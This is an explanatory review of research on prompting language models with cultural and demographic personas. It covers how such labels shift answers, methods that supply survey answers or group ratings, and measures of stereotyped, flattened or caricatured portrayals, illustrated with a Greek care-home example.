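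Newer models generally place countries close to their latest surveyed positions. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) found this when it asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate the whole distribution of answers for 40 countries, which avoids the problem with single answers. The result looks like progress, since *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that older models' answers for different countries bunched together near the middle of most scales, although the two tests used different measures.

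The newer models tend to describe a country as it was several years before the latest survey. They capture only part of the change since earlier surveys and rarely reflect a reversal. If that holds for Greece, where the importance people place on God has fallen sharply since 2017, a model given the label "Greek" would describe a more religious country than the one the daughter lives in. Even these models are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026.

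### Small changes to the prompt

Khan and colleagues tested how much trivial changes to the format of a question affect the answers of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Either change often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries on the same questions, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

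They also told the models to answer as people from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Using software to optimise the prompt with real survey answers reduced this to about twice as far. These are poor results, even though the comparison is probably a little unfair to the models, because a country's answer aggregates many people's answers and a model has to pick one option.

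A study's finding can depend on whether its response scale has a neutral option. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced such a ranking with a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

The wording of a persona prompt also affects how a model responds. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of persona prompt on five open models. Some prompts assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some described a third person, some presented the same facts as an interview, and some gave only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". In most models, interviews and names produced more varied self-descriptions, with fewer words that set a group apart from White or male personas. The interview format also brought survey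 answers somewhat closer to the real group's.

Although all the prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups. Using names and interviews in the prompts almost eliminated this. But names also caused errors, as when a surname common among Black Americans led one model to invent a history enthusiast from Paris. The smallest of the five models, OLMo-2-7B, did best, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B was among the worst.

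Giving a model a persona sometimes changes its judgments very little. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models label texts in the role of various people. When GPT-OSS-120B judged hate speech, the level of agreement between its personas was almost the same whether they differed in age, religion or race. On two other tasks, the researchers compared the models' labels with those of real people in six groups defined by age and ethnicity. Giving a model the matching persona hardly improved its agreement with a group, and it reduced agreement with older African Americans for two of the three models.

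### Measuring a persona effect

All this suggests that a developer should measure what a label does. The next problem is how long the measurement stays valid. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied this with 57 attributes, from age and country to risk tolerance and sleep quality. (This is a different Zhou from the critic of cultural datasets.)

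They define a persona effect as a change in log odds. Suppose a model must choose between keeping an ageing father at home (A) and moving him to a care home (B). The log odds of A are:

z = ln P(A) − ln P(B)

In an invented example, a model chooses A with a probability of 80% when the persona includes "You grew up and live in India", and 50% when it names the United States instead. The log odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the persona effect is 1.39. A second effect of the same size would raise the probability from 80% to 94%. Log odds account for a probability having less room to rise as it nears 100%.

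Zhou and colleagues measured these effects in seven small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters), before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They call the factor by which training multiplies an effect its gain. For example, if the Indian persona's effect is 1.39 before training and 2.78 after, the gain is 2.

The simplest theory is that training scales every persona effect up or down by the same factor. The alternative is that the factor differs for each attribute in each of three kinds of question: opinions, decisions and judgements of other people's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues estimated both versions on 181 questions and tested their predictions on 45 new ones.

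A single gain predicted a lot, but separate gains predicted better in six of the seven models, significantly so in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. In OLMo-3, training strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question. Separate gains reduced the typical prediction error for OLMo-3 from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds, which is only about 4%, but the improvement held in every check, including reversed answer order and an independent set of questions. So persona effects have a structure that someone can learn and use on questions the model hasn't seen.

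### Why the effects don't carry over

The pattern of gains across attributes is mostly specific to each model. Zhou and colleagues used the gains from each model to predict each of the others, which makes 42 combinations, and allowed one adjustment for the second model's overall strength of response. In 40 of the 42, the borrowed gains predicted worse than a single gain for all attributes. A more flexible method, which could ignore the borrowed pattern where it didn't help, avoided the significant losses but barely improved the predictions.

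They give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose training multiplies country effects by 1.1 and religion effects by 0.9 in one model, and does the reverse in another. The uncentred correlation between the two sets of gains is 0.98 because all four numbers are close to 1, but each effect's gain is above 1 in one model and below 1 in the other. A developer who applies the first model's gains to the second will therefore have about four times the squared error of one who assumes a gain of 1 for everything.

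Rewording the prompt causes the same problem within a single model. In one test, the new prompt referred to the persona in the third person, as "the respondent", and phrased the task differently. Newly estimated gains worked better than the old ones in all six models tested. Replacing only the worked examples in the prompt did less harm, and the old pattern often remained useful. It also often remained useful when the researchers changed the persona's country.

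Adding more details about the person can nearly erase the effect of a single trait. In models that had not yet had assistant training, Zhou and colleagues found that a trait kept only 2% to 10% of its effect when they put it into a long profile. A developer who tests "Greek Orthodox" alone has therefore not measured its effect within a page of information about the user.

### A stronger response is not a better match

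A language model that responds more to a persona can match people's answers less well, so a strong response is not good evidence of understanding. Zhou and colleagues used American survey answers to make eight comparisons between versions of a model. The more responsive version always had assistant training, and in six of the eight comparisons it matched people worse. In the worst case, its prediction error was 1.41 nats higher, which means it gave people's actual answers about a quarter of the probability that the better version did.

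Much of this came from overconfidence. A model might put 99% on an answer that 60% of a group gives. Adjusting each model's confidence recovered nearly all of the loss, and human data on 32 questions was enough.

The adjustment can't correct a model that gets the direction of a difference between two groups wrong. If a model wrongly predicts that older people are keener on care homes than younger people, a stronger response to age makes its answers worse. On a separate set of survey questions, models got the direction right only 57% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time, so the differences were real.

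These results come from small models, two-option questions and American surveys. Persona effects may transfer better in large commercial models, but this needs testing, because GPT-5.4 and Claude respond quite differently to the same country prompts.

### What to test again

Suppose the developer of the Greek assistant has tested "The user is Greek Orthodox" and is happy with the results. She should repeat the test if she changes the model, the language or the test's answer options, adds other facts about the user, or rewords the label, including from "the user is" to "answer as". New examples in the prompt probably need only a quick check. When a new survey comes out, she should compare the model's answers with people's answers again, since the model's information about Greece may be years old.

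This need not take many prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that 64 questions per attribute were enough for an updated estimate to beat the old one in most of their tests. With one label and one alternative, that is 128 prompts for each wording. She should try several wordings and both orders of the answer options to see whether the label's effect is larger than the noise. Some prompts should ask for open-ended advice, because a model that picks the right option may still not give the right advice.

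It is harder to find out how the label should affect the assistant's advice. To do that, she needs survey answers from the group and from the people she is comparing it with. Orthodox respondents in the Greek sample accepted the duty to care for an ill parent about as often as the whole sample did. If adding "Orthodox" to "Greek" changes the assistant's advice about the care home a lot, the survey offers almost no support for the change.

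## Supplying examples, survey answers or training data from the group

A developer who has evidence from a group's members can use the prompt or training to show the model what the group values, instead of only naming the group. For the Greek assistant, she could paste in survey answers, show the model how Greeks rated earlier advice, or train a model on Greek data. All of these take more work than typing "Greek Orthodox", so they are worth doing only if they make the answers noticeably better.

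### Survey answers in the prompt

The least resource-intensive method is to show the model how people in a country answered other survey questions. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) used 237 World Values Survey questions that Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein had already turned into fill-in-the-blank sentences with two possible answers, such as "important" or "unimportant" for how much religion matters to the speaker. Choenni and Shutova preceded each test sentence with five others, completed with the target country's majority answers. They chose the five that shared the most letters and words with the test sentence, and sampled ten answers from the model.

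Without the examples, Llama3-8B failed to give the American majority's answer all ten times on 117 questions. The examples brought it closer to the majority on 73% of these, usually removing most of the error. Randomly chosen examples worked less well. The method doesn't change the model's internal settings, so it can only use links between values that the model has already learned.

The scoring rewards unanimity. Six in ten Greeks agree that children must care for an ill parent, but a model that agreed six times out of ten would count as misaligned, while one that agreed every time would get a perfect score. The 73% covers only questions with room for improvement, so it leaves out any correct answers that the examples might have made wrong.

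Survey answers are much worse at predicting what people prioritise in a concrete situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Re3Culture, a dataset collected from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a questionnaire about ten broad values, such as conformity and self-direction. They then picked realistic situations, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote the response they thought appropriate. The order of two values on a person's questionnaire matched the order in that person's ranking for a situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

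A language model matched the values participants selected in each situation to the ten broad ones, which probably added noise and lowered the figure. But priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but far below it in questions about personal life choices. So even a daughter's own questionnaire answers would be a poor guide to what she would prioritise in the care-home decision, and her country's average answers are even less specific to her.

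Yao and colleagues therefore also asked participants for principles about particular topics, such as what people should do for their parents. Participants answered separately for themselves and for what they thought their community expected. Developers often confuse the two. The order in which participants ranked their values added some information beyond the list itself. An AI judge found 95.3% of the written responses consistent with the participant's ranking and 84.5% consistent after the researchers swapped the top two values, so most responses fitted either order.

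Participants could use a situation only if they rated it at least 4 for realism, for importance to their culture, and for how much their culture's judgement would differ from others'. Situations on which most cultures agree are therefore scarce in Re3Culture, and a model that learned only from it could overestimate cultural differences.

### A community's description of itself

Communities on the discussion site Reddit publish descriptions of themselves, which a developer can copy for free. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, tested whether these descriptions help a model react to news as a community would. Their test, CARE, contains 9,947 highly rated comments from 207 communities on 2,166 news articles from 2020, all related to COVID-19.

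Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote a comment on each post under three conditions. In the first, they had only the article, and in the second, they also had the community's name. In the third, they had the name and the self-description and were told to reason about the community's values before writing. GPT-5 then labelled the attitude and tone of the real and simulated comments.

The extra information generally improved the models' overall picture of the communities, such as which ones tended to be more negative. It did little to help them predict a community's reaction to a particular article. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude 63% of the time with only the article, 62% with the name and 60% with the description and reasoning. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 59%, 63% and 62%.

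For example, about 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote without community information. With the description and reasoning, Gemini's overall share fell to 22%, but its comments matched the tone of real reactions to the same article less often than before.

The models had less room to improve than these figures suggest, because even the most popular real comment matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time. Wen and colleagues found that adding the name improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's match on tone for 79 communities and worsened it for 85. Each community had only about 11 posts, so many of those changes could be due to chance. Still, a developer who saw only the improved averages would wrongly expect better answers to individual questions.

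### Examples that the group has rated

A developer can give the model past questions with answers that group members liked or disliked, instead of a description of the group. Systems that do this usually retrieve the examples most similar to the new question. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPICA* that the system should also consider whether an example reveals something the group cares about.

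Their system starts with a bank of questions, each with five kinds of answer, such as a refusal, a list of facts, several perspectives or a recommendation. Members rate how appropriate each answer is from 1 to 5. The system then computes two scores for each stored question. Agreement is the negative of the variance between members' ratings of the same answer, averaged over the answers. Contrast is the variance between one member's ratings of the different answers, averaged over the members.

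Suppose two Greeks, Anna and Nikos, rate a refusal, several perspectives and a recommendation for three stored questions:

| Stored question | Anna | Nikos | Agreement | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should my mother live with us? | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Which day should I visit her? | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Should my sister give up her job to help? | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 1 | −2.67 | 2.67 |

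The question about living together is the most useful example because both raters have strong views and agree. Neither cares how the assistant answers the question about visits, and they have opposite views about the sister's job. The system adds the two scores to ordinary similarity, using weights estimated separately for each group, and puts the best matches in the prompt. GPT-4o did best when the prompt included both the group's favourite and least favourite answer.

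Chen and colleagues tested this on four American groups: religious and non-religious Democrats and Republicans. When GPT-4o received examples chosen only by similarity, Democrats preferred the result to its normal answers, but Republicans preferred the normal answers. With the new scores, all four groups slightly preferred the adapted answers. Both Republican groups rated them 0.16 points higher than the similarity-only version on the five-point scale. Across all four groups, the gain was 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. The much smaller Llama3-8B barely benefited.

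The improvements are tiny, and the agreement scores behind them are unreliable. The 544 raters judged 15 questions each, so each question and model had only two raters per group, and two people can easily agree by chance. Preferring examples with high agreement also tends to hide disputes within the group, so a model might never learn that Greeks disagree about the sister's job.

### Models trained on community text

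An older approach gives each community its own model. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained six small models, one on news and one on Reddit text for each of three political leanings (left-wing, centrist and right-wing). Each small model comments on the user's question, and a larger main model uses the comments according to the kind of pluralism the developer wants.

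For an Overton-pluralistic answer, the main model summarises all the comments. For a steerable one, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and answers with its help. For a distributional one, it produces a separate set of answer probabilities dᵢ after reading each comment, and the system averages them with weights wᵢ for each community's share of the population:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆

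If two communities of equal size gave "agree" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the combined probability would be 0.6. This average still reflects the minority view, which a list of majority answers would leave out.

The gains on American survey questions were modest. Given only a label such as a party or religion, ChatGPT predicted the group's most common answer 53.1% of the time, and the community models raised this to 56.4%. To cover people outside the West better, Feng and colleagues added a model trained on Asian or African material from CultureBank, the collection of customs from online comments. This brought the system's answers 5.2% closer to survey answers from Japan and India, and 6.7% closer to those from Nigeria and Kenya.

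The main model still limits how well the method works. On average, its summaries reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of the summary sentences came from no community model. When it picks a comment for "Greek Orthodox", it also has to rely on its own representation of Greek Orthodox views, which is the problem the community models were supposed to solve. The ChatGPT and Llama models in these tests are obsolete, and newer ones may summarise more faithfully, but a better summary can't correct community text that misrepresents the community.

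### Fine-tuning on survey answers in Singapore

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so the information no longer has to be in the prompt. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tried this with the World Values Survey answers of 2,012 people in Singapore. They used 214 questions and 98 subgroups defined by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs. They asked the model to answer as "a typical Singaporean" who was, for example, Chinese and Buddhist, and counted the subgroup's most common answer as correct.

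They first measured how much the subgroups disagreed. Let p(m) be the share of subgroups whose modal answer is m. Their diversity score for a question is:

−Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) / log₂(n)

Here n is the number of subgroups or the number of answer options, whichever is smaller. The score is 0 if every subgroup has the same modal answer and 1 if the modal answers are spread as evenly as possible. In one example, 12 groups, divided by sex and age, were asked how worried they were about a war. The modal answer was "very much" in the four groups of women aged 35 or over and "not much" in the other eight. The numerator is 0.92, and with four answer options the denominator is 2, so the score is 0.46.

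Religious questions had the highest average score (0.318) and questions about trust and social ties the lowest (0.084). But the score doesn't account for the size of a majority, so two groups that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as disagreeing, while two groups in which 51% and 99% choose the same answer count as agreeing. When Tan and colleagues compared the full distributions of answers instead, religion still came first, but the two rankings of the twelve topics were otherwise almost unrelated.

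GPT-4.1 predicted 57.4% of the modal answers. Seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters averaged 45.0% before fine-tuning and 62.4% after it. Sailor2-8B, which specialises in Southeast Asian languages, rose from 35.6% to 72.0%, while Phi-4-mini gained only 3 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues trained the models on 50 subgroups and tested them on 48 combinations that were not in the training data, such as age with religion. These combinations were only partly new, because the questions and respondents were the same. For instance, the training data included the modal answers of 236 Malays, and 227 of those people made up the test group "Malay Muslims". Part of the gain may also come from learning Singapore's usual answer to each question, since every subgroup had the same modal answer on 49 of the 214 questions.

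Very little of the improvement carried over to open-ended answers. After training, Sailor2 easily beat GPT-4.1 at picking the right option. But when both models explained their views in character, an AI judge's ratings gave Sailor2 a win rate of only 25.5%, counting ties as half a win. An assistant that advises a family has to write such explanations, so the multiple-choice result is weak evidence of how good its advice would be.

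The models were initially better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans. Whether training made the models fairer depends on the measure. The accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups shrank from 24% to 18% of the best score. Tan and colleagues also measured how far each wrong answer was from the most common answer, as a share of the scale, and that gap grew from 28% to about 34% of the worst subgroup's error.

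These are relative gaps, and they can grow even when every group benefits. Among the groups defined by age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 (for Malays aged 55 to 64), and the smallest fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The difference between them shrank slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070, but grew as a proportion of the error. Training improved accuracy for the older Malays, but they started with nearly the lowest accuracy in that set of groups and gained the least, which is a more straightforward reason for concern than the relative gap.

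### Why modal answers remove minorities

Using only a group's modal answers as training data removes minority views before training starts. In the Greek sample, the modal answer on the duty to care for an ill parent was "agree", chosen by 42.6%. A training set like Singapore's would record only "agree" for Greeks, although 57% chose another answer.

The mathematics of training then pushes the model towards certainty. Fine-tuning reduces the loss, which for one example is −ln P(y), where P(y) is the probability the model gives to the recorded answer y. If the data contained every respondent's answer, with shares q(y), the average loss would be:

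−Σ q(y) ln P(y)

The loss is smallest when P(y) equals q(y), so the model would learn to say "agree" about 43% of the time and "disagree" about 14%. If the data contain only the most common answer, the loss is smallest when the model says "agree" every time, so a perfectly trained model would never give the other answers that Greeks gave.

Dividing Greeks into more subgroups does not necessarily help. If "agree" is the most common answer among men, women, young people and old people, the dissenters are missing from every row. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may silence minority views, and warn that careless users could treat group membership as determining a person's preferences. They suggest training on the full distributions of answers in future, which the survey data already allow.

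### Fine-tuning on a group's ratings

Developers can also train a model on how members rate its answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Each person rated five answers to gender-related questions for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

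Members of the same group also disagreed a lot about toxicity. Agreement within groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven models on different groups' ratings. Versions trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. Versions trained on liberals' ratings were more emotionally aware than those trained on conservatives', and the same was true of White participants' ratings compared with Black participants'. The differences were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

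These results are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. Black participants may have a different idea of emotional awareness from GPT-4o-mini's, in which case a lower score wouldn't show that the model being tested served them worse. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to ask Black users to compare the versions.

The clearest result came from comparing ways to handle disagreement among raters. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating of each answer. The extra training data from keeping every rating can't fully explain this difference, because training on a single average rating per answer worked nearly as well (0.229). Training only on answers on which all raters agreed cut toxicity by just 0.039. This method discarded most of the data, because raters disagreed about 85% of the time.

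Asking about separate qualities, as Ali and colleagues did, has an advantage over asking which answer people prefer, because people often prefer an answer for reasons other than their values. Yao and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave for their preferences in conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A model trained on Greeks' general preferences might therefore learn mostly to be helpful and learn very little about what Greeks value.

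### Are they better than a label?

| Input | Cost | Accuracy compared with a label | How members can correct it | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Almost nothing | – | They can object to the label, but not to what the model infers from it | Any group with a name, often badly |
| Survey answers in the prompt | Low if a survey exists | No direct comparison | Change a line | Only groups with enough respondents |
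| Rated examples | About $3,300 in pay for four groups | No direct comparison | Change an example or add ratings | Any group that can supply raters |
| Community models | Training and running several models | 53.1% to 56.4% | Replace that community's model | Groups that publish a lot of text |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Training, but short prompts afterwards | 45.0% to 62.4% | Correct the data and train again | At least 30 respondents in the Singapore study |

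The accuracy figures come from different models and questions, so they can be compared only within a row. Both sets measure how well a model predicts a group's most common survey answer, and they don't show whether users get better advice.

For the Greek assistant, putting the material in the prompt looks like the better first choice. A Greek daughter who saw the example about her sister's job could say it was wrong, and the developer could quickly remove it. If the model had learned the same assumption in training, she would have no specific example to object to, and retraining might not remove the assumption completely. Fine-tuning makes more sense for simulating surveys, where the model only has to pick the right option.

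None of these methods helps the smallest groups much. Tan and colleagues left out subgroups with fewer than 30 respondents, which excluded Singapore's Eurasians altogether and about 14% of respondents when they combined age with religion. Even with 30 respondents, a ten-point lead for the most common answer is only three people. If the 104 non-Orthodox people in the Greek sample were split into the six age groups used in Singapore, each group would average 17 people, so all six could fall below the limit. Rated examples are the most realistic option for groups this small, because a few dozen volunteers can supply them without waiting for a national survey.

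## How generated portrayals of groups differ from what members say

A developer can tell a model to answer as a fifty-year-old Greek Orthodox woman instead of recruiting real people to answer. Researchers can check the model's answers by putting the same question to real members of the group and comparing the responses. They have found two main faults. One is misportrayal, in which the generated text is closer to what outsiders say about a group than to what its members say themselves. The other is flattening, in which the generated text shows less variety than the members do.

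### Where the distortion might come from

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, attribute the misportrayal and the flattening to how developers train models.

Their explanation for misportrayal is that online text rarely records who wrote it. A Greek woman who posts about her father's hip operation seldom adds that she is Greek, so a model is unlikely to learn to connect her words with the label. People who do mention the label are at least as likely to be outsiders as Greek women themselves. A model prompted with "Greek woman" therefore draws more on text about Greek women than on text by them.

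Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards likely answers over the full range of answers. This argument is weaker as it stands, because a model that learned perfectly from every member's words would reproduce their variety. Something else has to remove that variety, such as later training that favours one style of answer. All four models they tested had been through some further training of this sort, and they suspect that it contributed to flattening in the GPT models.

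### Sixteen identities

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States to study 16 identities, defined by race, gender, both together, age, or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 outsiders answered as if they were members. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, each produced 100 answers "from the perspective of" a member.

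Wang and colleagues asked what it is like to be a person of a given identity in America today. They also asked for political opinions on subjects where the groups were likely to differ, and set tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. Everyone answered in free text. The researchers deleted phrases like "as a woman", then used six measures to see whether the generated answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'. Some measures counted shared words, while others used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

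The table counts the comparisons in which the generated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers. Each comparison is one measure applied to one model's answers to one question. A dash means the paper gives no count.

| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
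| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

The other eleven identities, including Black people, Asian people and Baby Boomers, are not among the consistent cases. Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal on the tasks of judging and rephrasing messages, because neither people's identities nor the models' personas changed the answers much.

They suggest that White people rarely mention being White, though others sometimes mention it, and that other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border, as if the impairment would be central to that person's views on immigration.

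Two details in the supplement weaken the result. In many cases the members' and outsiders' own answers didn't differ significantly, so being "closer to outsiders" may mean little. The differences were clearest for Black people and Black women, who are not in the table. Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers and judged that about 8 of the 100 outsiders imitating women had used one, compared with none of the 100 women. For non-binary people, the researcher counted 6 outsiders and 2 members. Wang and colleagues left these answers in. Two of their measures are based on the human answer closest to each generated one, which could easily come from a few chatbot-written imitations. This makes the result for women particularly doubtful. Nobody checked the answers about White people or people with impaired vision for chatbot use, so it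 may have affected those results too.

The evidence for flattening is much firmer. For all four models, generated answers varied less than members' answers for nearly every identity and measure. When Wang and colleagues coded each answer on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three points. The models' non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns. Non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, including one who used both "he" and "they".

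Flattening may also be worse for some groups than for others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 very short texts, such as stories and biographies, about Americans of four ethnic groups. Texts about African Americans resembled one another more than texts about White Americans did, by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, but only 0.04 between women and men. They had no human texts for comparison, so the study shows that variety differed between groups but not how much variety the texts should have had.

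### Three partial remedies

If writers rarely state their identity but often sign their names, prompting a model with a name might lead it to draw on text written by members of the group. Wang and colleagues tested this by prompting models with names such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man". The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to members' own answers, with exceptions such as Llama-2's answers for Black men. The effect was weaker for White men and women. Names can't help with blindness or non-binary gender, two of the worst cases, because a name doesn't reveal them.

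Developers can also raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. At temperature T, the system replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the next word is "duty" with a probability of 80%, "love" with 15% and "money" with 5%, a temperature of 1.4 changes these to 69%, 21% and 10%. Rarer answers become more likely, but so do unsuitable words at every step. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and even then it matched human variety only in wording, not in meaning.

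The last remedy, for developers who only want a wide range of reactions, for example to a new app, is to replace demographic labels with other descriptions. Wang and colleagues compared demographic labels with political leanings, personality types, star signs and short invented biographies. For every model, at least one of these alternatives produced as wide a range of answers as the labels, or wider. The biographies usually produced the widest range, partly because the models repeated details from them. But the comparison didn't involve any people, so a varied set of answers could still be unlike anything a real group would say.

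Wang and colleagues ran all four models in the summer of 2023. These models are now obsolete, so the percentages and counts above are weak evidence of how a current assistant would portray anyone. Wang and colleagues expect the faults to persist as long as developers train models in the same way, and researchers can check that prediction with newer tests.

### Counting marked words

Many of those tests use a method from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023). Linguists call a category "marked" when people mention it explicitly and "unmarked" when they take it for granted. For example, a news story might mention a doctor's gender if she is a woman but not if he is a man. Researchers ask a model to describe a member of a marked group and a member of an unmarked one, many times each, then look for words that are significantly more common in the descriptions of the marked group.

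Suppose a word occurs c₁ times among the N₁ words about the marked group, and c₂ times among the N₂ words about the unmarked group. It also occurs p times in P words of background text, which steadies the estimate for rare words. The odds of the word in set i are:

oddsᵢ = (cᵢ + p) / (Nᵢ + P − cᵢ − p)

The score is the difference in log odds divided by its approximate standard error:

z = (ln odds₁ − ln odds₂) / √(1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p))

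A word counts as marked if z is above 1.96. In an invented example, a model writes 10,000 words about Greek women and 10,000 about women of no stated nationality, and the background text has 20,000 words. "Family" occurs 60 times in the first set, 20 times in the second and 40 times in the background. That gives a z of 3.1, so the word is marked. "Church" occurs 9, 4 and 7 times in the same three texts. It is more than twice as common in the first set as in the second, but z is 0.96, so the difference could be chance.

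For a group such as Black women, a word counts as marked only if it passes the test against both White personas and male personas. Cheng and colleagues applied the method to 2,700 personas from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The marked words for White personas were mostly plain descriptions, such as "blue" and "blonde". The marked words for Black personas included "strength" and "resilience", and those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate".

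The method's main advantage is that it needs no prepared list of stereotypes. When Cheng and colleagues did use such a list, GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did, because the model described many of the White men as tall and athletic. But a marked word can be accurate. Real Greek women may well write "family" more often than other women do. A model could also avoid marked words by giving every group the same bland description.

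### Measuring caricature

Text generated for a persona can also mention the persona's identity where the subject doesn't call for it. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call this caricature. A text is a caricature if it is recognisable as the persona's (individuation) and dwells on the persona's defining features at the expense of the subject (exaggeration).

Suppose a developer suspects that a Greek Orthodox persona talks about its faith when asked about washing machines. She collects three sets of comments:

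- comments on washing machines by "a person"
- comments by a Greek Orthodox woman on no particular subject
- comments on washing machines by a Greek Orthodox woman

For individuation, a program tries to tell the first set from the third. If it can't beat guessing, there is no caricature. For exaggeration, she finds the words that distinguish the first two sets and uses their embeddings to draw a line from "washing machines" to "Greek Orthodox woman". If the three sets have average positions of −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 on this line, the score is:

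(0.1 − (−0.2)) / (0.4 − (−0.2)) = 0.5

The persona's comments on washing machines are then halfway to being comments about herself.

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's non-binary persona responded to the topic "Computers and Electronics" with remarks about identity and activism. Non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores in a simulated online forum. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as "Health" produced more caricature than specific ones. A developer might therefore get a less exaggerated answer by asking about a particular father and care home than about "elder care".

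A low score doesn't guarantee that a portrayal is free of stereotypes. GPT-4's "woman" persona scored low even though one of its comments was an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner. The measure also compares a model's outputs only with each other, so it can't show whether real members would bring up their identity on the same subject.

Caricature can also matter when personas interact. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) put personas into simulated social networks and found that the instructions describing their inner views polarized the networks politically more than the demographic labels did.

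### Newer portrayals beside self-descriptions

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared generated personas with the self-descriptions of 126 Americans. Each person answered six questions on topics such as their average day, aspirations and values. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. The prompts gave the participant's race; race and age; race, age and gender; or a full profile that also included occupation, nationality and relationship status. The models generated 1,512 personas in May 2025.

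Words that distinguished the models' Black personas from their White ones included "Atlanta", "jazz" and "resilience". Those for Hispanic personas included "salsa" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), and those for White personas included "hiking" and "town". Participants of all races wrote mostly about work, family and people, but the models still emphasized race, even with the full profiles.

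Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how much the texts for each group differed in meaning. These are the scores when the models knew only the person's race:

| Group | Generated personas | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| African American or Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

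The paper's formula can't produce an average much above 1 for a set of this size, so the researchers must have rescaled the scores, and only comparisons between them are meaningful. The participants' scores are almost equal across groups, while the models' scores are much lower for every group except White people.

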